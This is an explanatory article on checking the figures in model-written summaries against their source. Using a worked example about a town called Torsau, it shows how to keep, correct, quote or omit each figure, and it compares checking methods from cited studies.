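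Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to human labels, and 1,206 of those claims were unsupported. The checker flagged 1,035 of the unsupported claims, but also 1,549 supported ones. Deleting everything it flagged would cut the share of unsupported claims from 17 to 4 per cent and would also remove 27 per cent of the supported claims.

A claim can also be partly right. One summary said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source gave only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim removed the prison term too. Rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported part, which is better than deleting the claim or leaving it unchanged.

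Whether to correct a figure or omit it depends on how often the corrections are right. Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, a figure is worth including only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right. Cao and colleagues' corrector changed 19 of the faulty real summaries and got 11 right, or 58 per cent, so deleting the errors would have scored better. An editor who looks up the figure in the article should be right well over 75 per cent of the time.

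### Checking the summary of one town

Suppose the article on Torsau reads: "Torsau has 4,312 inhabitants. In 1910 it had 1,950. A charter of 1288 is the first to mention the town, which may be older. Torsau received market rights in 1455. The municipal forest covers 9 square kilometres." A model summarises it like this: "Torsau, founded in 1288, has 1,950 inhabitants and an area of 9 square kilometres. It has held market rights since 1455 and lies 310 metres above sea level."

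1. Write out each figure as a full statement, with the place, what the figure measures, the unit and the year. "1,950" becomes "Torsau has 1,950 inhabitants today".
2. Search the article for what the figure measures, not for the number. A search for "1,950" finds a match and seems to settle the matter, while a search for "inhabitants" finds the current population.
3. Keep the figure if every part of the statement agrees with the article. Correct it if the article gives one clear value for the same place, measure and year. Quote the article if it qualifies the figure in a way that a rewrite might lose. Otherwise omit it.
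4. Check the edited sentences again from the first step, since a correction can leave a neighbouring word wrong.

| Figure in the summary | What the article has | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1288 | First mention in 1288, perhaps older | Quote |
| 1,950 inhabitants | 4,312 now, 1,950 in 1910 | Correct |
| Area of 9 square kilometres | Only the forest | Omit |
| Market rights since 1455 | Market rights in 1455 | Keep |
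| 310 metres above sea level | Nothing | Omit |

The edited summary reads, "Torsau has 4,312 inhabitants and has held market rights since 1455. A charter of 1288 is the first to mention the town, which may be older." The editor could also have kept the figure of 9 square kilometres by changing "an area" to "a municipal forest", if the forest seemed important enough.

Four of the five numbers in the model's summary occur in the article, but only one is right. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) calls this intrinsic error "mis-referencing". In an example from *LAVA* (2026), which is about auditing financial documents, a system had to extract a start date that the document didn't contain, and gave the payment date instead. The wrong word can also be as small as "by". In one summary that HERMAN chose, insurance premiums would rise "by 9.5%", but in the article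 the tax on them would rise from 6 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

Automatic matching can miss such errors even when it takes context into account. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, record the noun that goes with each number to distinguish, for example, a purchase price from a yearly revenue of the same size. But their method accepts a number if its value matches any number in the source, and uses the noun only to choose between several matches. Torsau's 1,950 would therefore pass. The method also accepts values within 5 per cent of each other, which is far too loose for years.

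The next table compares four ways of treating the summary of Torsau.

| Method | Figures left | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Delete numbers that don't occur in the article | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Delete every unsupported figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep, correct, quote or omit | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last two methods both leave a summary without errors, so a check that only looks for unsupported content would rate them equally. But the third leaves only the date when Torsau received market rights. Katwe and colleagues make the same point with a bank's results, where a summary can repeat the revenue correctly but omit 1.5 billion dollars set aside for bad loans. An editor can catch such omissions by listing the figures a reader would expect in a town's summary, such as its population and area, and counting how many of those given in the article remain in the summary after the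 check.
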